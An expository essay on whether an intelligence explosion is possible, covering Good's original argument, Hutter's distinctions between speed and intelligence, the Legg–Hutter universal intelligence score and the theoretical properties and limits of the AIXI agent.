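# Whether intelligence can explode: bounded resources and universal measures of intelligence

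## What it would mean for intelligence to explode

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of intelligence to far beyond human level. "Human level" here means the performance of a median individual on most cognitive tasks, unless an author defines it differently. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems, with or without human help, do the research and design that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Real computers have finite processing power, energy and data, and people have disputed since the 1960s how far such a loop could go on them. The dispute is partly about engineering and partly about what "intelligence" measures and what it would take for that quantity to explode.

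### Good's claim

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the event its name in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage with this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity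 May Never Be Near*, both end the quotation just before it.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces Good's idea to a 1959 paper. A more concrete version appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably get to a human baby, and for a small percentage more to "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and a note at the end of the essay defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has happened before in any science.

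This modest definition concerns the pace of discovery. It does not require any quantity to become infinite, and one could check it without measuring intelligence. Good also allowed that machines might have a ceiling. They might be superb at retrieving information and competent at translation, yet uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. The missed dates don't refute his core claim, which is that if a machine surpasses people at designing machines, a runaway follows. That claim is weaker because Good didn't specify the size of each improvement or the time between improvements, so a chain of ever better machines could consist of very small or very slow steps.

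### Speed, intelligence and infinity

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, took up the question of what exactly is supposed to grow. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with most of what Chalmers had written in defence of Good's argument. His complaint was that Chalmers had got by without a proper definition of intelligence, and that without one it is hard to say what an explosion would look like or who would notice it. He proposed separate names for events that people tend to run together:

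- A *speed explosion* is a rapid increase in computing speed or computing resources. Nobody's decisions need get any better.
- An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid increase of intelligence to far beyond human level. It may level off at some finite value.
- An *intelligence singularity* is infinite intelligence in finite time.

The last of these is a case of singular growth, which passes every finite value before some fixed date. Walsh gives the standard example, the function 1/(1−t), which is 100 when t is 0.99 and 1,000 when t is 0.999, and has no finite value at t = 1. The exponential function 2^t also passes 1,000, at about t = 10, but it is finite at every date. Walsh points out that many people who predict a "technological singularity" argue only for exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

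Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, technology changes so fast that nobody can predict the consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which he uses himself, is Good's explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. Both he and Hutter expect physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but neither thinks this settles much. The serious disagreement is about large finite increases. Hutter argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a planet converted into the best computers physics allows would still be vastly different.

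Definitions also differ on how far beyond human level an intelligence explosion must go. Good's machine has to surpass any individual human. For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the process ends with capabilities far beyond those of biological humanity as a whole. Chalmers suggests a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A machine could easily meet Good's standard and still get less done than the world's scientists do together, so a claim that an explosion is likely, or impossible, may be true by one of these standards and false by another.

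Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that if intelligence doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same history looks like a runaway on one scale and steady progress on the other. He assumes that some "appropriate and reasonable" scale exists. This is a big assumption, because no one has a natural unit of intelligence like those for computing speed.

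### A society on faster computers

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a society of simulated people, something like scanned human minds living in an online game world, and asking what happens when their computers improve. His thought experiments use three terms from the theory of decision-making. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, such as a chess program. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations from, which for the chess program is the board and the opponent. A *reward* is a number that comes with the observations and measures how well the agent is doing, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one.

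Suppose first that the extra computing power speeds up the whole simulated world evenly. The inhabitants cannot tell, because their clocks and surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts do, and every exchange between agent and environment goes as before. If they have a window onto the outside world, they see it slow down, and with fast enough growth in computing power it would appear to stop. If the first simulated year takes one outside year, and each later one takes half as much outside time as the year before it, an endless series of simulated years fits into two outside years. Ray Solomonoff used the same arithmetic in his 1985 argument that computers which design computers would need ever less time for each doubling of speed. Hutter compares the simulation to an astronaut's fall into a black hole, which takes a finite time by the astronaut's watch but forever by a distant observer's.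 In the simulation the roles are reversed, since the endless time passes for the inhabitants and the observer outside sees all of it in a finite time.

So a speed explosion, even an infinite one, can leave every individual exactly as intelligent as before. But this thought experiment assumes that the passage of time outside the society doesn't matter. Once the society interacts with the rest of the world, its speed matters. If its members do a thousand years of medical research while one year passes outside, the outsiders receive a thousand years of medical advances in a year, which would easily meet Good's definition of "explosive".

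At first, Hutter says, outsiders can record what goes on and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Then their recording equipment fails to keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. He supports this with information theory. A society short of memory has good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise, so an ever more intelligent society might look more and more like noise to outsiders. He then asks whether an explosion that neither insiders nor outsiders experience has happened at all.

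Hutter's argument from compression shows only a limit on the observer. A compressed file looks random to someone who lacks the program that unpacks it, but it still contains the same information. Hutter also grants that the insiders might talk to outsiders slowly, in pieces a human brain can digest, though he expects this to stop being useful after a while. In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that past accelerations had no sharp boundary beyond which outsiders could no longer understand the change. Farming societies changed faster than the foragers around them, and industrial cities changed faster than the farmers around them, and outsiders found it gradually harder to follow as change sped up.

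Outsiders can also judge by effects, and Hutter's own scenarios include many. In what he calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers until no better computer is possible. In an outward explosion, the computers stay the same while their number grows, at a rate ultimately limited only by the speed of light, and people find themselves competing for matter with something they cannot outwit. Outsiders who could not follow the computers' conversation would still have reason to say that something had happened in the second case.

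### When only one side speeds up

If a single agent is sped up but its environment is not, the world seems slower to the agent, and the agent has more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions up to a point, since there may be a limit to how much an agent can do with limited information, however long it thinks.

Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time. He has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out, but he calls this only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a human mind running faster. Vinge compares the weak kind to a dog's mind running very fast,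 and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Walsh adapts the example, saying that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Good expected computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to do a very large number of things at once, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from him.

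Vinge's dog example is persuasive, but it shows only that speed is not enough for some minds. Hutter's treatment is more careful. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any point and give better answers the longer they have run. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves looks further ahead and plays better on a faster machine, given the same amount of time. Other programs, especially ones that have to learn in complicated settings, stop improving well short of the best possible result however much computing power they get. Vinge's dog is that kind of program, but nobody knows whether a human mind is. A person with a thousand extra years could learn new mathematics, invent a notation and write things down, none of which a dog can do.

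Whether speed counts as part of intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and neither of the simple definitions works. If intelligence is what a system achieves within a fixed time, then speed is part of it, and the two are not independent, contrary to Chalmers. If it is what a system could work out given unlimited time, speed no longer matters, but neither do most other differences between systems. A patient person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. Given unlimited time and paper, that person would match any machine, so no machine could count as more intelligent. The program, rather than the person, may well deserve the credit, but then we need to say what makes one program better than another, and in practice people judge that partly by how much a program gets done in the time available.

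Hutter asks a version of this himself. If two programs give identical answers to every input but one gives them sooner, is the faster one more intelligent? He leaves the question open and concludes that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

The environment could instead speed up while the agent stays the same. Hutter's example is an office worker whose colleagues are very slow to reply. If the colleagues speed up, the worker gets more done and has more information for each decision. The limiting case is instant access to all information, which he compares to a much faster internet. Here too there is presumably a ceiling, because an agent with limited computing power can search through and use only so much information.

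In this case the decisions get better although the agent has not changed, so anyone who thinks of intelligence as a property of the agent should say that its intelligence has stayed the same and its circumstances have improved. The result also depends on whether the environment waits for the agent to act. Speeding up the environment is equivalent to slowing down the agent, which does no harm in correspondence chess but a great deal in blitz. Hutter's remark that the agent does not necessarily become dumber holds for the office, where replies sit in a pile until someone reads them, but it would not hold for a driver in traffic that had become ten times faster.

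### More individuals

The new computing power could instead go entirely into adding people, without making anyone faster. Each individual then has the same resources as before, and Hutter concludes that each one's intelligence stays bounded even if their algorithms improve. He also says that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" in a society whose total computing power is fixed, even if its algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, and it is among the more doubtful claims in the paper. Any fixed amount of hardware presumably sets some limit, but that limit may be far above what present programs achieve with it. Chalmers considered software, not hardware, the biggest bottleneck to human-level AI.

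A larger society may produce more inventions per year, and someone who regards it as one organism might say that its intelligence had exploded. Hutter is unsure. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than a single ant or bee, but he sees no clear positive correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good the decision is. Chalmers reports that Solomonoff had already discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, so the idea is as old as the argument about speed.

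*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares adding more minds with making one mind faster. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra people help when a job splits into independent parts, but they add communication overhead that a single fast mind does not have. A group can also include people who know different things and approach a problem differently, though the post adds that a single fast system could vary its approach too.

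Science ought to be the test case, since the number of scientists has grown enormously. One commenter on the post used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. If so, total output hardly changed, which the commenter blamed on poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A graphene researcher said that within a few years, experiments in his field had gone from putting a few wires on a sheet of carbon to something "insanely hard", and he doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. These are forum comments, the estimate rests on one person's lists, and both explanations fit it. Still, they give a reason not to assume that a million artificial researchers would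 make science a million times faster, though no reason to think they would add nothing.

### Towards a measure

In each of these cases, whether intelligence counts as exploding depends on the observer, the clock, or the choice between individual and group. Hutter concludes that progress depends on saying what intelligence is, and he favours defining it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Expressing that ability as a number requires deciding how much weight each environment gets, and the proposal is to give simple environments more weight than complicated ones. The definition of "simple" comes from the theory of computation.

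A *universal computer* can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop that imitates an old games console is an everyday example. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine, print that data and stop. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a program that prints "0" a million times takes up a few hundred bits at most. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the record itself.

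The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. There are 2^n sequences of n coin flips, and fewer than 2^(n−20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than n. Each program prints at most one sequence, so fewer than one sequence in 2^20, or about one in a million, can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A different reference machine gives different complexities, but for any two machines the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one imitate the other.

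A quantity is *computable* if some program is guaranteed to output it in finite time, however long that takes. The prime factors of a thousand-digit number are computable because a program can try every possible divisor, though the search could take billions of years. A quantity is *incomputable* if no program can output it in every case, and Kolmogorov complexity is the standard example. Suppose that a program of ten thousand bits could compute the complexity of any sequence. A slightly longer program could then go through all sequences in order, measure each, and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. But this program would be only a little over ten thousand bits long, and it would have printed a sequence that no program of under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the measuring program cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer measuring program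 if the million is replaced by a large enough number. People can still find upper bounds on a sequence's complexity, as they do whenever they compress a file.

These terms let us separate three questions that Good's argument treats as one. The first is whether intelligence has a maximum. On the measure that Hutter helped to devise, it does, and an ideal agent called AIXI reaches it, though AIXI is incomputable. The second is how far people are below any such maximum. Hutter suspects the distance is large but admits that he cannot rule out the opposite. The third is whether self-improvement could cover that distance, and how quickly. An answer to one question need not settle the others. In 2016 Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he argued that there would be no runaway because people might have to painfully program much of the improvement themselves.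 A maximum would not by itself rule out an explosion in Hutter's finite sense, which requires only a large gap above human level and a process that crosses it fast.

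## Measuring intelligence by goals achieved: the Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

Hutter's preferred definition of intelligence comes from earlier work with the AI researcher Shane Legg. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all by psychologists. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, defined it in terms of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. W. V. Bingham defined it in terms of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg in terms of achieving whatever one wants to achieve in life.

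Legg and Hutter saw three features in common among definitions of intelligence. An intelligent individual interacts with something outside itself. It can succeed or fail, so it must have some goal. Most of the definitions also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual cannot know its surroundings fully in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

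Legg and Hutter picked these ten definitions because they took a similar view, and they discuss others separately. They say Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are, so their definition can include machines that succeed by means people don't have. They also wanted an absolute number, because an IQ only places a person within a population, and the population of machines changes every year.

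### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter use rewards to tell an agent its goal, as animal trainers do, because a dog or a simple program needs something more basic than an explanation in words. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

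An environment in this sense includes the task as well as the world, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments.

The agent and the environment take turns. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every possible history. The framework does not depend on how the agent works inside.

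In 2012, Hutter left open whether a faster program is more intelligent than a slower one that gives identical answers. Because the environment waits for each action, both programs have the same policy and get the same Legg–Hutter score, even if one takes a second and the other a century. Representing blitz chess would require making every clock tick a separate round. The slow program would then do nothing in most rounds, which would be a different and worse policy.

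Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their score. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would score highly if it did well in enough environments. The score measures how good a policy is, whether or not any physical machine could carry it out.

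### The formula

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E,

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the policy, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, averaged over any chance events.
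- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of program length.

The cap on total reward makes it possible to compare agents over an endless future, without choosing a round at which to stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Without the cap, both totals would be infinite over an endless future, so they couldn't be used to rank the agents.

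The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per round. But that percentage determines how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. At 5%, it has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require a longer horizon, whatever percentage is chosen. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. Each environment's rules then determine how much early and late rewards are worth. In one of their examples, the agent has to alternate between two actions, and the reward for doing so halves every round, so a slow learner misses most of the total. The cap also stops an environment from dominating the score just because its rewards are larger numbers.

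Some critics replied that the real universe has no such cap on rewards. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe contains no rewards. Something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent, and the cap applies to that interpretation. Strictly, this goal system should be a third component, separate from the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. The agent must not control the goal system, because it could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

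The restriction to computable environments excludes worlds that have no finite description, which no computer could run as a test. It still allows chance, because a program can compute that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though nobody can compute the next flip. Legg and Hutter also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. Weights of 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1. If coin flips supply the reference machine's program, the chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). On the kind of machine that Legg and Hutter use, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so a series of flips can produce only one program, and the chances of all programs together cannot exceed 1. Since no environment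 gives a total reward above 1, every score lies between 0 and 1.

But many other sets of weights would also add up to 1. These weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 58 as wrong, so they already test whether people apply Occam's razor.

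Occam's razor can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?". Anyone who answers yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who answers yes. An intelligent person would have noticed the pattern by then and would answer yes, while someone who hadn't noticed it might answer no and survive. A sensible measure should still favour the person who noticed. The weights do this on average, because a world in which the pattern continues has a shorter program, and so more weight, than one in which it holds twelve times and then breaks.

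A simple environment can still be difficult. The rules of Go fit on a page, but the game is extremely hard to play well. A very complicated environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### Two small examples

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns 0.9 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.1 in C. A generalist earns 0.6 in each.

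| Environment | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 0.5125 | 0.525 |

The specialist's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and the generalist's is 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525. The generalist wins narrowly, whereas a plain average would put it ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. If the specialist earned 0.93 in A instead of 0.9, it would win. If its results in A and C were swapped, its score would drop to 0.2125.

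Real specialists are usually in this last position. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, even perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations and usually repeats the best one, because such a learner gains a little in almost any environment with some structure. They don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might do about as well. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because K is incomputable, but researchers have built practical tests on approximations to it.

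The second example shows why the highest possible score can be lower than the available reward. An agent is tested in two worlds that look identical. In each, it presses either a left or a right button, and the episode ends. In Left World, which has weight 1/2, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In Right World, which has weight 1/4, the rewards are swapped.

A policy that presses left with probability p scores p/2 + (1 − p)/4, which is largest at p = 1, where it equals 1/2. A policy whose choice could depend on which world it was in could score 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. More computing power cannot close this gap of 1/4, because no computation would tell the two worlds apart.

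An agent can recover the lost score by learning which world it is in. If a sign names the world, an agent that reads it scores 3/4. If there is no sign but the agent gets two presses, each worth at most 1/2, it can press left first and switch to right if nothing happens. It then earns 1 in Left World and 1/2 in Right World, for a score of 5/8.

### How AIXI works

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Its name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi). Hutter defined AIXI several years before the score, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) gives a long introduction to it. He also defined an ordering of policies by intelligence, which he constructed to match AIXI's equations and which puts AIXI at the top. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their score derives from this ordering, so AIXI's top score is no evidence that it is intelligent. That claim has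 to rest on the argument from informal definitions and on what one can prove about AIXI's behaviour.

AIXI starts by considering every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, including environments that contain other agents or whose rules change over time. It assigns each hypothesis a starting probability using the *universal prior*, which has the same weights as the score, 2^(−K(μ)). Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to environments that respond to actions.

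After each round, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair, with weight 1/2, or two-headed, with weight 1/4, so the odds are 2 to 1 that it is fair. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. After three heads, the weights before rescaling are therefore 1/16 and 1/4, and the odds are 4 to 1 that the coin is two-headed. A single tail would permanently rule out the two-headed hypothesis.

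To predict what will follow an action, AIXI averages the predictions of all surviving hypotheses by their current weights. Hutter calls this average the mixture, and ξ stands for it. AIXI then plans with the mixture as its model of the world. The value of an action a is

value(a) = Σ ξ(e | history, a) × (reward in e + value of the best action after e),

where the sum runs over every possible combination e of observation and reward. The last term has the same form again one round later, so the calculation branches through all possible futures, with AIXI choosing the best action at each of its turns. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, sees what happens, updates and plans afresh.

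AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because the value it assigns to an action includes the benefit of what it would learn. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.05, while the right button has a 1/3 chance of giving 0.1 every time and a 2/3 chance of never giving anything. With one round remaining, the right button's expected reward is only 0.033, so AIXI presses left. With ten rounds remaining, pressing left throughout gives 0.5. If AIXI presses right first, it gets 1.0 in total if the button gives rewards, and 0.45 if it doesn't, because it then switches to left for the other nine rounds. The expected total is 0.63, so AIXI tries the right button when enough rounds remain to use what it learns.

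*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, contrasts AIXI's exploration with that of learning programs that get a bonus for anything new. AIXI explores only where the information should increase its reward, and stops exploring once it is certain enough.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but other policies can beat it in particular environments. In the two-button example with a single press, AIXI presses left, so it earns nothing in Right World. A policy that always presses right does better there, even though following it takes little intelligence.

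Longer experience does not always fix this. Hutter describes a pair of worlds in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other. Whatever an agent does first leads to hell in one of the two worlds, and nothing it learns there can raise its reward, so no agent can be close to optimal in both.

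Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could do so. Hutter states the underlying theorem more carefully. If some policy learns to do well in every environment of a given class, then so does an agent that plans like AIXI but considers only hypotheses from that class. The agent is therefore different for each class. The theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can learn to do well in all of them. The same first action can lead permanently to high reward in one environment and to low reward in another, and the agent can't know in advance which one it is in.

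Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, citing a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not become optimal in all computable environments even in the long run. They add that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even at a problem as simple as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. This is because AIXI may explore too little. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids, so it can avoid an action forever because it wrongly expects a bad result. Extra exploration would help, but no agent can score higher than AIXI, so an agent that explores more and does better in the long run may have a lower score.

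Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If two policies that don't choose at random ever act differently, some computable environment leads to the first situation where they differ and then rewards only the choice of the supposedly inferior policy. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from a policy that always presses the same button.

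This leaves the weighted average. It is a genuine optimum, but it is only as meaningful as the weights.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's prior depends on the behaviour of every possible program. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow, so no computer can calculate the prior exactly. Even if one could, planning would be infeasible. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations per round, looking 20 rounds ahead means examining 10^40 futures.

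For some incomputable quantities, a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated this way, because a program can keep searching for shorter descriptions. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can do this for AIXI, at least as Hutter originally defined it.

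One obstacle is ties. If two actions have equal values, it doesn't matter which AIXI takes, but a program that keeps refining its estimates may never establish that they are equal. The other obstacle arises when AIXI plans for an endless future. The original definition of value then assumes that the environment never ends, which is even harder to check. Leike and Hutter avoid the first obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value differently. A program can then approach such an agent in the weaker sense. Genewein and colleagues write that more and more powerful systems can approximate AIXI from below, which is true of its performance but not of its exact choices. Versions of AIXI with limits on time and program length are computable, but still far too slow to use.

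### Agents that are part of the world

Incomputability also causes a problem inside the theory. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI. It has no accurate hypothesis in which it is an object in the world, running on hardware that somebody could damage or improve. If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the truth among its hypotheses. Bayesian updating reliably finds the truth only if the truth had some weight at the start, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

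Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, tried to fix this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, whereas AIXI has hypotheses about environments. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

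For this to work, the list of hypotheses has to include universes with agents as powerful as the one doing the predicting. Meulemans and colleagues use an earlier invention called a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same oracle. Ordinarily this leads to paradox, because a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases. With its help, they prove that their agents do have a grain of truth, so there is a consistent solution even when agents must predict each other's predictions.

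Embedded agents also behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defection even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent that recognises its copy cooperates, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. The universal prior makes this cooperation more likely because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

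The repair requires an agent to treat its own action as evidence, as evidential decision theory does. The more orthodox causal decision theory rejects this because my choice does not cause my copy's choice. The agents also remain ideals, since no ordinary computer can supply the oracle's answers. The main result about groups of these agents is that they converge to a state in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs about the universe. This is weaker than acting well given how similar the agents really are. I think this work repairs AIXI's theory but is not a step towards building such an agent.

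### Our world and all the others

A different objection is that an average over all computable worlds is irrelevant to people, who live in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no information about roads. Google's driving system starts with a great deal of information about them, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. In the three-environment example, somebody who lives in A should prefer the specialist, regardless of the scores.

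Genewein and colleagues raise the objection themselves and make several replies. Limiting the measure strictly to tasks of current and future human interest would need strong assumptions about which tasks those are, and it would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest that a softer version could keep every environment but give the interesting ones more weight, for instance by choosing a different reference machine.

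They also argue that comparing AIXI with a trained system is unfair, because AIXI is a learning procedure and should be compared with the procedure that trained the system. A finished system should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data. A specialised system may still score higher on a particular set of tests, but they say AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows broader.

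This deals with the car example fairly well. An AIXI that had studied millions of hours of driving would know about roads, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to drive badly. But the Legg–Hutter score does not measure performance after that study, because it starts every agent with no experience. The argument about broader tests also has a gap. People may agree that intelligence should cover a wide range of tasks and still disagree about how much each should count, and the universal prior gives very little weight to any environment with a long description. City traffic surely takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so an agent could go from hopeless to excellent at driving with almost no change in its score, unless the same improvement also helped it in much simpler worlds. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally and take from it only the idea of a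 continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the end.

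## Measuring intelligence by compression and prediction

Another family of measures scores only how well a system predicts, leaving out actions and rewards. AIXI needs to predict well to choose well, so prediction is plausibly a large part of intelligence. It is also easier to measure, because a better predictor can compress data into a smaller file, and anyone can check the file's size.

### Why prediction and compression are the same ability

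Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, a program that reads the text so far and gives every possible next symbol a probability. A method called arithmetic coding lets them use it to send the text in fewer bits. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols in the same way, and so on. If the symbols of a three-symbol message had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval is 1/64 wide, and identifying it takes about log2 64 = 6 bits. The receiver uses the predictor to repeat the divisions and recover the message.

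Encoding a symbol with probability p therefore takes −log2 p bits. Encoding 1,000 symbols takes about 152 bits if the predictor gives every correct symbol a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 bits if it can only narrow each symbol down to two equally likely options. Overconfidence lengthens the code, since a symbol that the predictor gave a one-in-a-thousand chance takes almost 10 bits.

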